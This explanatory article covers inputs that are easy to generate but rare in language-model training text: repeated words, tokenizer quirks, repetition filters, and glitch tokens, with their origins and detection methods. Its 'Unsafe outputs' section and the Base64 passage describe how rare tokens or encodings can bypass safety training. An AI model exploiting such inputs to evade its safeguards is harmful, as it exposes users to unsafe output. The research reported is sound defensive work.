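# Inputs that are easy to produce but almost absent from a language model's training text

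## What makes an input cheap to produce and rare in training text?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit its training text, a huge collection of writing mostly from the web. What people type into a finished model usually resembles something in that collection. Some inputs do not, such as one word repeated ten thousand times, a question in a strange encoding, or a million blank spaces. Anyone can produce these in a few seconds with a short script and no access to the model, yet they hardly occur in the training text. Models often handle them badly, partly because of how they process text.

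### Tokens and training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single bytes, each represented by a number. Developers fix the full list of tokens, the vocabulary, before training begins. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding. This method, which comes from a compression algorithm according to *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair.

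For example, suppose a tiny corpus contains "that" six times, "the" four times and "hat" three times. The pair t-h occurs ten times, more than any other, so the first merge creates the token "th". The most common pair is then a-t, with nine occurrences, so the second merge creates "at". The word "that" now consists of "th" and "at", which occur together six times, more than any other pair. The third merge therefore makes "that" a single token, while "hat" still takes two. Real tokenizers perform tens of thousands of merges. The resulting tokens suit ordinary prose best. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, one token covered a little over four bytes of English but only about two bytes of computer code.

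A model uses each token's number to look up its embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. If a token almost never appears in the training text, training barely changes its embedding. This is the usual cause of glitch tokens, which a model cannot even repeat correctly.

Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, learning to predict the next token of collected text. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material and 50 billion tokens for practice with long documents. These three stages took over 90 percent of all the compute. Post-training, which is far smaller, then turns the text predictor into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse.

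### The two measures

A standard measure of how easy an input is to produce is Kolmogorov complexity, which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) explains as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, the Python expression `"apple "*10000` has 14 characters and produces 60,000. Tokenizers generally encode a common word and its space as one token, so the model receives about 10,000 tokens. Making the input ten times longer adds only one character to the expression. For *n* copies, the expression needs nine characters plus the digits of *n*, so its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

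The shortest program that prints a 10,000-token essay is essentially a compressed copy of the essay plus code to unpack it. Compression makes prose only several times shorter, not thousands of times, so the program is still long.

The measure has two known weaknesses. It depends on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for an object can produce that object with a very short program. It also cannot be computed exactly in general, only bounded from above. Neither weakness matters much here, because an upper bound is enough to show that an input is easy to produce, and a short script that generates the input provides that bound. Showing that an input is hard to produce is more difficult, because a string that looks complex may have a short program that nobody has found.

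Inputs that are easy to produce are also few. There are fewer than 10^28 Python programs of up to 14 printable characters, while a vocabulary of 100,000 entries allows 10^50,000 different inputs of 10,000 tokens. This difference makes it conceivable to list inputs by the length of the program that produces them.

Rarity is best measured for a family of inputs, such as "stretches of text in which one word fills a thousand positions in a row", as a share of all stretches of that length in the corpus. Counting exact strings doesn't separate rare kinds of text from common ones, because even an ordinary paragraph, if newly written, has never occurred before.

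Repetition itself is not rare in training text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) lists the most common ten-token sequences in several training corpora. In C4, a widely used collection of web text, ten question marks in a row occur 9 million times and ten full stops 7.2 million times. *The Pile* (2021) counts thirteen-token sequences in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most training sets draw, and reports 11 million occurrences for dashes and 5.8 million for asterisks. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) shows that phrases also recur, with exact repeats of ten, fifteen and even twenty tokens inside a single 2,048-token sample of Wikipedia.

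A row of dashes and the word "apple" repeated ten thousand times are both easy to produce, but only the row of dashes is common in training text. The published counts do not show where repeated text goes from common to rare. A single run of a hundred question marks contains 91 overlapping sequences of ten, so the 9 million sequences counted could come from many short runs or from far fewer long ones.

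### Why a model's own probabilities cannot replace the count

The usual way to estimate how rare a text is from a model's own predictions is to compute its perplexity, though this is a rough measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token. Text that the model predicted well has low perplexity, so high perplexity should indicate unusual input.

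In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), the probability a model assigned to a repeated word rose with almost every additional copy. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports the same increase, and when the repeats were in the prompt, the model's uncertainty dropped sharply after the second cycle.

Suppose, using made-up but plausible numbers, that a model reading "apple" repeated 10,000 times gives the first "apple" a probability of 0.0001, the second 0.5 and every later one 0.99. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about 110, an average of 0.011 per token, so the perplexity is 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. For an essay of equal length, at a typical average of 3 per token, the total is 30,000. The model therefore assigns the repeated apples a higher probability than the essay by a factor with some 13,000 digits, even though its training text may not contain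 a single such run.

A model can predict further repetition with high confidence even though highly repetitive text is scarce in its training data. One reason is that words tend to recur in ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) measured this in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had occurred in a 1,024-token window, the more likely it was to occur again. A network may also lean towards repetition before training, since *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) found that randomly initialized GPT models also tend to generate simple, repetitive sequences. Even rare examples of looping in the training data can have a large effect. In a toy navigation task in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), one training example in a thousand looped forever. This made no noticeable difference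 early in a run, but once the model had begun to loop, the probability that it would repeat the loop again rose towards 1.

A model's confidence in a repeated word is also local. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measures the word's probability at two places in 13 models. Directly after the block of copies, the probability rises with each added copy. One clause later, it rises and then falls, and in 12 of the 13 models the average curve turns down before the thirtieth copy. Low perplexity within the run is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles the text that follows.

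People who assemble training data noticed this problem early. The Gopher team considered ranking documents by the likelihood a model assigns them, but noted that repetitious text can score well despite being low quality. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes one filter for high perplexity and separate filters for repeated characters and words, which would be unnecessary if the perplexity filter caught repetition.

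### Why training text contains so few of them

People have no reason to write one word ten thousand times. Machines do produce such text, through crawling errors and spam, and *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) describes arbitrarily repeated sequences as common on the internet but rare in clean training text. Curators remove these sequences because, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), they may cause pathological behaviour in the final model, which can get stuck in loops when it generates text. This also removes examples from which the model could learn to process repetitive input.

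Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, is a current open example. It takes its repetition filter from an earlier dataset, DCLM, which took it from Gopher. The Gopher rules delete a web page that exceeds any of these limits:

| Measurement within one document | Limit |
|---|---|
| Duplicate lines, or duplicate paragraphs, as a share of the total | 30% |
| Characters inside duplicate lines, or inside duplicate paragraphs | 20% |
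| Characters taken up by the most frequent two-word sequence | 20% |
| The same for three-word and four-word sequences | 18%, 16% |
| Characters inside all repeated five-word sequences | 15% |
| The same for six to ten words | 14%, falling to 10% |

A page that only repeats the word "apple" far exceeds the word-sequence limits. A run of repeats inside a longer page can pass, because the limits are proportions, and 300 copies in a page of 5,000 words make up only about 6 percent of it. Dolma 3 has a later step that should catch most of these runs. It removes the surplus copies of any sequence of 500 bytes or more that occurs at least twice. A run of at least 85 copies of "apple " contains the same 500 bytes twice, shifted by one word, so it meets the rule as written.

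The length rules removed about 40 percent of 252.6 billion web documents, the symbol rules 22 percent and the internal-repetition rules 12.5 percent. The remaining filters and the removal of duplicates left 9.7 billion. *FineWeb2* (2025), another open dataset, keeps Gopher's length rule of 50 to 100,000 words and tunes the repetition limits for each language. Some curators have tried stricter settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) lists a variant that lowers the limit for two-word sequences to 14 percent.

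The training window also limits how long a run can be. Olmo 3 was trained on text in pieces of 8,192 tokens until the final long-document stage, so a run of 10,000 tokens could not fit into one piece for more than 99 percent of training. These limits don't rule out such runs entirely, because Gopher's repetition rules apply only to web pages, and code and books enter the training data by other routes.

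The scarcity results from developers' choice to filter. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the repetition filter alone to raw Common Crawl text, and only 45.3 percent of the data remained. (The Dolma figure is smaller partly because other filters had already been applied, and it counts documents, not tokens.) They then trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that, with enough compute, those trained on unfiltered text did better than those trained on filtered text. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice at about 10^30 operations, far beyond any present training run, so the filters will probably stay for a while.

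### Rare in pretraining, or only in post-training

An input can be common in one stage of training and rare in the next. Base64, a scheme that writes any data using 64 plain characters, appears in code and old emails across the web, so a large model can learn to read it in pretraining. But the example conversations used in post-training are almost all in plain language. A model may therefore be able to read a request in Base64 but have had little training in responding to one as an assistant. The run of apples, unlike Base64, is rare in both stages.

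A model will probably misinterpret an input that is rare in its pretraining text. If the input is rare only in the post-training data, the model may understand it well but answer without the restraint it learned for ordinary requests.

Two better-known ways of making a model misbehave fall outside the class. The first is a gradient search by an attacker who holds the model's weights. The search computes which change of token most raises the chance of a wanted answer, and repeats this until a string of gibberish works. Such strings are rare but hard to produce, because a program that prints one must either store the string itself or include the search and the model's billions of weights. The definition rules out access to the model for this reason. The second is a persuasive request in ordinary prose, which is neither rare nor easy to produce, since the training text is full of prose and somebody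 has to think up the request and write it.

### Does "out of distribution" mean anything here?

Researchers call an input out of distribution when it differs in kind from the training data. For an image classifier trained only on dogs, a cat is out of distribution. The idea seems harder to apply to a language model. The training text covers nearly every subject, every input consists of tokens from the vocabulary, and the model gives a sensible answer to a question about an object invented a minute ago, even though the question is a new string.

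*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4. The corpus should contain practically no typing errors, so typos are almost certainly new to the model. The experimenters split the text into single characters and then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words.

Counting how often each family of inputs appears in an open corpus applies the same idea at full size, and it requires only a frequency, not a sharp line between inside and outside. This only partly answers the objection. The word "apple" repeated ten thousand times belongs to the family "one word thousands of times", which is rare, and also to "text with a lot of repetition", which is common. Which description matters depends on how the network generalizes. If training on ten question marks in a row also prepares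 the network for ten thousand apples, the rarity is harmless. Only testing the model can show whether it does. Outsiders can't count families in a closed model's training text, so they have to infer rarity from open datasets with similar filters.

### Does rarity hurt accuracy?

Early evidence came from arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often each number occurred in its training corpus, the Pile. They measured the gap between the model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers and its accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 percent of multiplication problems right, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points. It got 88.2 percent of addition problems right, with a gap of 16.8 points.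 There was hardly any gap when it converted decades to years, perhaps because that only requires adding a zero.

The GPT-J multiplication result is old, and the correlation could have other causes. Later work strengthened the link for facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports both a causal and a correlational relationship between a model's accuracy on a question and the number of relevant training documents. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 was more accurate at encoding probable text than improbable text with a simple letter-shifting cipher. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses corpus counts to predict, before training starts, when a small model will acquire a fact. On fresh facts, the prediction explained 78 to 79 percent of the variance in how the model's preference for the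 right answer developed. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes persistent failures on low-frequency knowledge despite better average performance, which suggests that scale has not closed the gap.

All of this concerns rare content in ordinary sentences, and even the "rare" numbers of Razeghi and colleagues occurred millions of times. Applying the result to a rare form, such as one common word repeated many times, is an extrapolation. The word's own frequency may matter little there. In *When More Becomes Less*, the word's frequency had a small but reliable effect on how far the probability fell after the block of copies, while the choice of model and sentence frame explained about sixty times as much.

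## Why do some vocabulary entries make a model misbehave?

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding glitch tokens by accident. They were studying the embeddings of the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, and had sorted them with k-means, a method that groups nearby vectors around centres. Many clusters contained related words. But the tokens nearest to the centres were often the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which had no visible connection to the clusters and rarely belonged to them. Many of these strings were among the tokens nearest to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the shortest vectors.

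When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then tried twelve wordings of the request on an older GPT-3 model with the randomness turned off. The outputs included claims not to have heard, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, other glitch tokens, and insults. Some answers changed from run to run, which should not happen with the randomness off. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

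To count such tokens, the researchers prompted a model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A few thousand looked suspect, so they gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374. About 133 of these caused stalling, invented words or abuse. The other 241 were mostly fragments of familiar words, which ChatGPT completed, turning "bsite" into "website" and "ignty" into "sovereignty". This is a much milder fault, but later counts of glitch tokens often include it.

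### Where the strings came from

SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are Reddit users who appear on a leaderboard for r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together, so a typical comment is just a number. The entry " davidjl" probably has the same origin. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, points to the user davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts there. GPT-4 still misread that entry as "jndl" or "JDL". Other entries appear to come from the back ends of online shops and the log files of games.

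A name attached to that many posts appears often enough for byte-pair encoding to merge it into a single token. The posts are almost useless as training text, and a curator who wants prose will drop them. The name then stays in the vocabulary, but the model has no text to learn it from.

### What training does to an unused entry

Developers often build the tokenizer on a smaller corpus that differs from the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains what happens to a vocabulary entry that occurs only in the tokenizer's corpus.

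A model's input embedding table has one row for each token. At each training step, the model's prediction error is used to compute a gradient for each row, which is the direction of change that would raise the error fastest, and the row is moved the opposite way. If a token never occurs in the input, its row's gradient is always zero, so these updates leave the row at its random starting values. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the values slightly at every step. With a plausible decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, each step multiplies an unused row by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, its values are about 5 percent of their original size.

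The output side works differently, because every token competes at every position. The model computes a score for token *i* by multiplying its final internal vector *h* with the token's output vector *w*<sub>i</sub>. In plain gradient descent, one position changes the output vector by

−η (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>) *h*

where η is the learning rate, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave the token, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the token was the right answer and 0 if not. For an entry that never occurs, *y*<sub>i</sub> is always 0. Every step therefore pushes its vector away from *h*, and the push only fades once the model gives the token almost no probability. All unused entries receive nearly the same pushes, so they end up pointing in a similar direction.

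Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible output tokens. In these models, training still changes the vector of an unused entry, but only in ways that make the token less likely as an output. This may partly explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found their tokens bunched together, which they had no good explanation for.

If a mismatch between the two corpora is the cause, the same tokenizer should produce few bad entries in a model trained on matching text and many in a model trained on other text. Land and Bartolo's results fit this prediction. For each model, they took the 2 percent of tokens whose vectors looked least trained and tested them with prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed as bad if its probability stayed below 1 percent.

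| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 / 993 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX used the Pile both to build its tokenizer and to train the model. OLMo reuses the tokenizer with different training data, and has over ten times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-NeoX. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean. But OLMo's training text is open, so Land and Bartolo could count its tokens directly, and they found that the state of a token's vectors tracked its frequency across ten orders of magnitude. Oddly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model OpenAI made the tokenizer for.

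### Why the rest of the network cannot recover

When somebody types the string, the tokenizer produces the unused entry and the network looks up its vector. That vector is close to zero, random, or shaped only by training updates that made the token less likely to be predicted. The later layers were trained on the vectors of tokens that did occur, and no training example corrected a wrong response to this one. Their response therefore depends on how they happen to treat similar vectors. Repeating the token is especially hard because the network must identify it from a vector that carries almost no information about it, then give a high score to an output whose score training has lowered.

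This is why a single space can change a model's answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into two ordinary tokens and the model answered appropriately. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model wrote about curry dishes.

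Attempts to repair glitch tokens support the same conclusion. *GlitchProber* (2024) traces glitch tokens to abnormal values in the middle layers, and correcting those values repaired about half of the tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaced faulty entries in ten models with smaller tokens that spell the same text, without changing the models themselves, and this fixed 85 percent of the entries. The fault therefore lies mostly in the entry, since the same text usually works when it is split into other tokens.

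### The main types

User names are only one kind of leftover. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examines three models for writing code. In StarCoder2, 44 percent of the under-trained tokens are variable names or parts of them, and many probably come from a single large code repository that dominated the tokenizer's corpus. In the other two models, which have larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens are non-Latin words or characters. The same leftover can also appear in models from different developers. Land and Bartolo list "ForCanBeConverted", a piece of a code identifier, for Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3.

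Merging produces fragments as a by-product. To build " TheNitromeFan", byte-pair encoding first has to create " TheNitrome", which then stays in the vocabulary. If "Fan" follows nearly every occurrence of " TheNitrome" in the corpus, the tokenizer almost never outputs the shorter token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) cites an estimate that such fragments make up about a tenth of the tokens in major tokenizers.

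Another group consists of single bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, but UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, uses only 243 of them. Some vocabularies include all 256, and the other 13 can never occur in valid text. In GPT-2, the ASCII control characters other than the line break also appear untrained.

Developers leave some entries unused on purpose. GPT-J has 143 dummy tokens that round its vocabulary up to 50,400, and many models reserve entries so that later training can give them a function. A few reserved tokens do appear in the training text, probably because code and tutorials about language models mention them.

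These types differ in whether an ordinary user can enter them. Anyone can type a leftover name, and because many vocabularies are public, a short script can print every entry without running the model. These names are therefore both easy to produce and almost absent from training text. A fragment needs the right surrounding text, or the tokenizer merges it into a longer token. Valid text never produces spare bytes, and many interfaces strip reserved tokens from user input.

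### How the faults look

Li and colleagues made the first broad survey. They tested seven models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, which use three tokenizers with 182,517 entries in total. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. If the model failed any of the three tasks, they counted the token as a glitch token, and they found 7,895 of them. They sorted the responses into five symptoms. The shares below are for failures on the repetition task.

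| Symptom | What the model does | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Answers a string of symbols with other symbols | 72.4% | 29.7% |
| Question repetition | Restates the request or asks for the string | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Spelling mistake | Returns a similar word, such as "werden" for "wurden" | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Incapacity | Declines the task | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hallucinatory completion | Returns something unrelated | 0.8% | 15.5% |

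Glitch tokens also produced longer answers, 199 tokens on average against 59 for normal ones.

The definition also covers entries that are not under-trained. GPT-3.5 misspelling the ordinary word "hierarchy" counted as a failure, and so did GPT-4 refusing to repeat an offensive word. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up over 2 percent of the tokens in popular chat datasets, which would be impossible if they were all absent from normal text. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 use the same tokenizer but had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, about a third. If under-training were the only cause, the overlap should be larger. Some of the 7,895 glitch tokens probably reflect small models' poor spelling.

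Newer models still have the problem. *GlitchPatch* cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. Using the same three tasks, it counts 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, or 11.9 percent of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's stricter test typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 percent. In five models, 70.7 percent of a random sample of tokens that met the broader definition caused at least one failure on practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying a sentence or completing some code. They come up fairly seldom, in about 1.9 percent of the questions in four standard benchmarks.

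### Unsafe outputs

Glitch tokens can also make a model produce output that its safety training should prevent. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that simple ways of exploiting these tokens bypassed safeguards in the models tested, with an average unsafe rate of 96.36 percent. Editing the faulty embeddings, without any retraining, reduced that rate to 2.87 percent. The researchers disclosed the findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

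The effect carried over to other model families, other tokenizers, commercial systems and moderation systems. Under-training explains this only partly, because a string that forms one faulty entry in one vocabulary often splits into ordinary tokens in another, so the second model receives no badly trained vector. The vocabularies may share some under-trained entries, as they do with "ForCanBeConverted", or a meaningless string inside a request may disrupt refusals even when its tokens are well trained. A comparison with nonsense strings made of well-trained tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

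*GlitchPatch*, which has the same lead authors and so is not independent evidence, gives a much lower rate. For each of three models, the team wrote 1,000 harmful requests and inserted a random one of the glitch tokens it had detected into each. Another language model classified the outputs, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 93 percent of a sample. On average, 23.4 percent of the outputs were unsafe, ranging from 17.3 percent for Llama-3.1-70B to 30.9 percent for Mistral-7B.

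The random draw probably matters a great deal. The definition is so broad that the draw often picks a token with a mild fault, such as one whose letters the model miscounts. The 23.4 percent is therefore a rate for a typical faulty entry, while the 96.36 percent comes from work on deliberate exploitation. An attacker has no reason to choose tokens at random, so an attack could exceed the lower rate. The repair results also depend on the test. The same embedding edit left 2.87 percent of outputs unsafe in the first paper and 8.8 percent in the second.

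*GlitchPatch* has no control with the same harmful requests and no glitch token, so the models may have answered some of the 23.4 percent anyway. The repair is a partial substitute for that control because it changes how the tokenizer splits the faulty string but not the text. It lowered the unsafe rate to 6.1 percent, so about 17 of the 23 percentage points depend on the faulty entries and not on the wording.

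### What leftover tokens reveal about training data

A string gets its own vocabulary entry because it was frequent in the tokenizer's corpus, so a public vocabulary reveals something about text that the developer never published. How the model handles an entry is evidence about a second corpus, the one used to train the model. The network's input does not include a token's spelling, so if the model can translate a rare token, that token probably appeared in its training text.

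Lennart Finke used this reasoning in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025). OpenAI's model card for its open *gpt-oss* models describes their training text only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The models' tokenizer extends the one OpenAI uses for closed models, so the open weights can help researchers choose tokens to test on GPT-5. Finke sorted the tokens by the length of their embeddings and found Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites near the top of the non-English ones. He then asked several models to translate about 50 of these phrases and name the language, testing each phrase four times. GPT-5 got some right every time, including names of adult sites, and failed completely on others, many of them about lotteries.

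Finke concluded that GPT-5's training text contained phrases from adult websites, but OpenAI may not have collected the sites themselves. The phrases could have come from GitHub, a site for sharing code, where some projects contain spam or lists of phrases to block. Models did better on phrases with more search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448). A reader of the article objected that many factors affect the length of an embedding. This weakens the selection step more than the translation test, which doesn't rely on length.

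Miyashita breaks the table of output vectors into its main directions and scores each token by how strongly it takes part in them, giving more weight to the stronger directions. In the larger gpt-oss model, Chinese lottery and gambling spam scores about 0.87, against an average of 9.95. The low score suggests these phrases are likely glitch tokens, which are common in the tokenizer's corpus but rare in training. Finke found long input vectors for similar phrases, so a token's input and output vectors can give different impressions of how well it is trained.

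In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the main directions contain words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. He infers from the model's weights that these words were over-represented in the training text, but he has no counts from the corpus. The words are just as prominent after post-training as before it. Unlike a glitch token, an over-represented word has had plenty of training, so the model might produce it too readily.

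## Can every faulty vocabulary entry be found and repaired?

A vocabulary is finite, so a program can test every entry, which is impossible for most kinds of rare input. Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 entries, so asking three short questions about each produces about 745,000 answers. In *GlitchProber*, full scans of five smaller, older models took an average of 27 hours each on a workstation with two graphics processors. That is very little computing compared with training a model. But scanning single entries doesn't cover combinations, and Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary allows 62 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test.

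Researchers have still put much of their effort into shortcuts, which pick out the most suspicious entries and test only those.

### Ranking entries by their vectors

Land and Bartolo first check whether ordinary text can produce each vocabulary entry. A program converts the entry to text and runs the tokenizer on that text. If the tokenizer returns a different entry, ordinary text never produces the original one. In Cohere's Command R models, over 1,400 emoji entries added by hand failed this check. Land and Bartolo exclude such entries, along with those that contain only part of a character, because a test question cannot include them.

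They rank the remaining entries with one of two indicators. If a model has separate tables for input and output, they use the length of the entry's input vector *e*<sub>i</sub>:

‖*e*<sub>i</sub>‖ = √(*e*<sub>i1</sub>² + *e*<sub>i2</sub>² + … + *e*<sub>id</sub>²)

Weight decay shrinks the vectors of unused entries, so a short vector is suspicious. If the model shares one table between input and output, they use direction instead. They average the output vectors of *n* entries that are known to be unused, such as reserved dummy tokens, to get a reference vector *u*. Then they compute each entry's cosine distance from it:

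*d*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − (*w*<sub>i</sub> · *u*) / (‖*w*<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖*u*‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Training pushes all unused entries in a similar direction, so a small distance is suspicious.

The ranking has no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo check only the top 2 percent, using prompts that repeat the entry. This misses few severe cases. To measure how many, they ran the test on all 49,575 eligible entries of OLMo v1.7 and confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the top 2 percent by vector length. Other versions of the indicator find up to four more.

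How well faulty entries can be found depends on how the developer trained the model. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so its unused input vectors never shrank and only the output vectors were informative. The repetition test can also be wrong. In AI21's model Jamba, the start-of-text marker appeared throughout training, but only as input. The model assigns the marker a probability of about 10^-8 as output, so the marker fails the test despite being well trained.

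Closed models don't expose their vectors, so Land and Bartolo asked the models to copy lists of strings. They chose the strings from open models with the same tokenizer or from long entries that form part of even longer ones. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o garbled many of the strings. Claude 2.1 garbled some, while the Claude 3 models copied all of them, probably because Anthropic had changed the tokenizer.

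### Clusters, activations and uncertainty

Faulty entries lie close together, and GlitchHunter, a tool by Li and colleagues, uses this to narrow its search. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into dense groups. It then tests 5 percent of each group, keeps the groups with enough faults, and repeats the process on the tokens in those groups until nothing changes. This cut the average search from six hours to under an hour and a half.

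Li and colleagues report that their tool, GlitchHunter, finds 63 percent of faulty entries on average, but *GlitchProber*, a later paper, reports 27 percent. Much of the gap seems to come from what each team counted as faulty. On Llama 2 7B, GlitchHunter found about 1,500 faulty entries in Li and colleagues' test and 1,955 in the later one. But Li and colleagues found about 900 faulty entries in a random half of the vocabulary, which implies a total near 1,800, while *GlitchProber* counts 6,425.

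The GlitchProber tool runs a repetition test on a random tenth of the vocabulary and records internal values from the network's later layers. These are the attention weights, which set how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the values in the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. The tool compresses these to 75 numbers per token and trains a classifier to separate faulty tokens from normal ones. The classifier screens the rest of the vocabulary, and a repetition test checks each token it flags. This took 89 minutes on average and found 64 percent of the faulty entries. The reported precision of 100 percent is guaranteed because the final check is the same test that defines a faulty entry.

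Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token *t* and compute the entropy of its prediction at the point where the copy should appear:

*H*(*t*) = −Σ<sub>v</sub> *P*(*v*|*t*) ln *P*(*v*|*t*)

Here *P*(*v*|*t*) is the probability of token *v* at that point. If the model puts 99 percent on one token and 1 percent on another, the entropy is about 0.06. If it spreads its probability evenly over a thousand tokens, the entropy is 6.9.

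Computing this for every token would amount to a full scan. The tool therefore starts from one token *t*<sub>0</sub> and estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours:

*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) + *g* · (*e*<sub>t</sub> − *e*<sub>t0</sub>)

where *g* is the gradient of the entropy with respect to the embedding. This straight-line estimate is only accurate nearby, and larger neighbourhoods generally gave worse results. The tool tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats.

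Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens picked by the entropy search included 612 faulty ones on average, compared with 554 for Land and Bartolo's ranking, which sorts the vectors, and 41 for GlitchHunter. The entropy search's modest advantage over sorting was not uniform. On Llama 3.1 8B, sorting had found more faulty tokens after 1,000 picks (664 to 568) but fewer after 2,000. An entropy search should also tend to miss tokens that a model misreads with confidence, since their entropy is low.

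GlitchQuiz, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, looks for faulty entries using only the model's answers. It gives the model Li and colleagues' three tasks (repeating an entry, spelling it and counting its characters) in several wordings. For *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues used the three tasks to test every entry in ten models. Testing every entry is slower than a targeted search, but it requires no assumptions about what a faulty vector looks like.

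### How many entries are faulty?

The answer depends heavily on the test. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, tested nearly the whole vocabulary of Llama 2 7B with a single repetition question, which makes four counts for a model with 32,000 entries:

| Source | Test | Faulty entries |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in all of three prompts; top 2% of suspects only | 20 |
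| Li and colleagues | Tasks with worked examples in the prompt | About 1,800 (implied) |
| Fan and colleagues | One repetition question, with the start of the answer supplied | 4,743 |
| *GlitchProber* | One repetition question | 6,425 |

The last three used the chat version of the model. All four tests involve repeating the token, so most of the variation in results must come from the wording of the prompt and the strictness of the threshold. A small model may fail to repeat a string because it misunderstood the request, and worked examples reduce that risk.

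The 2026 scan of ten models gives much higher shares than Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1 percent. Between 11.86 percent (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50 percent (Mistral-7B) of entries failed at least one of the three tasks. Tang and colleagues also give the counts under narrower definitions, shown here as shares of the vocabulary for six of the models:

| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any of the three |
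|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

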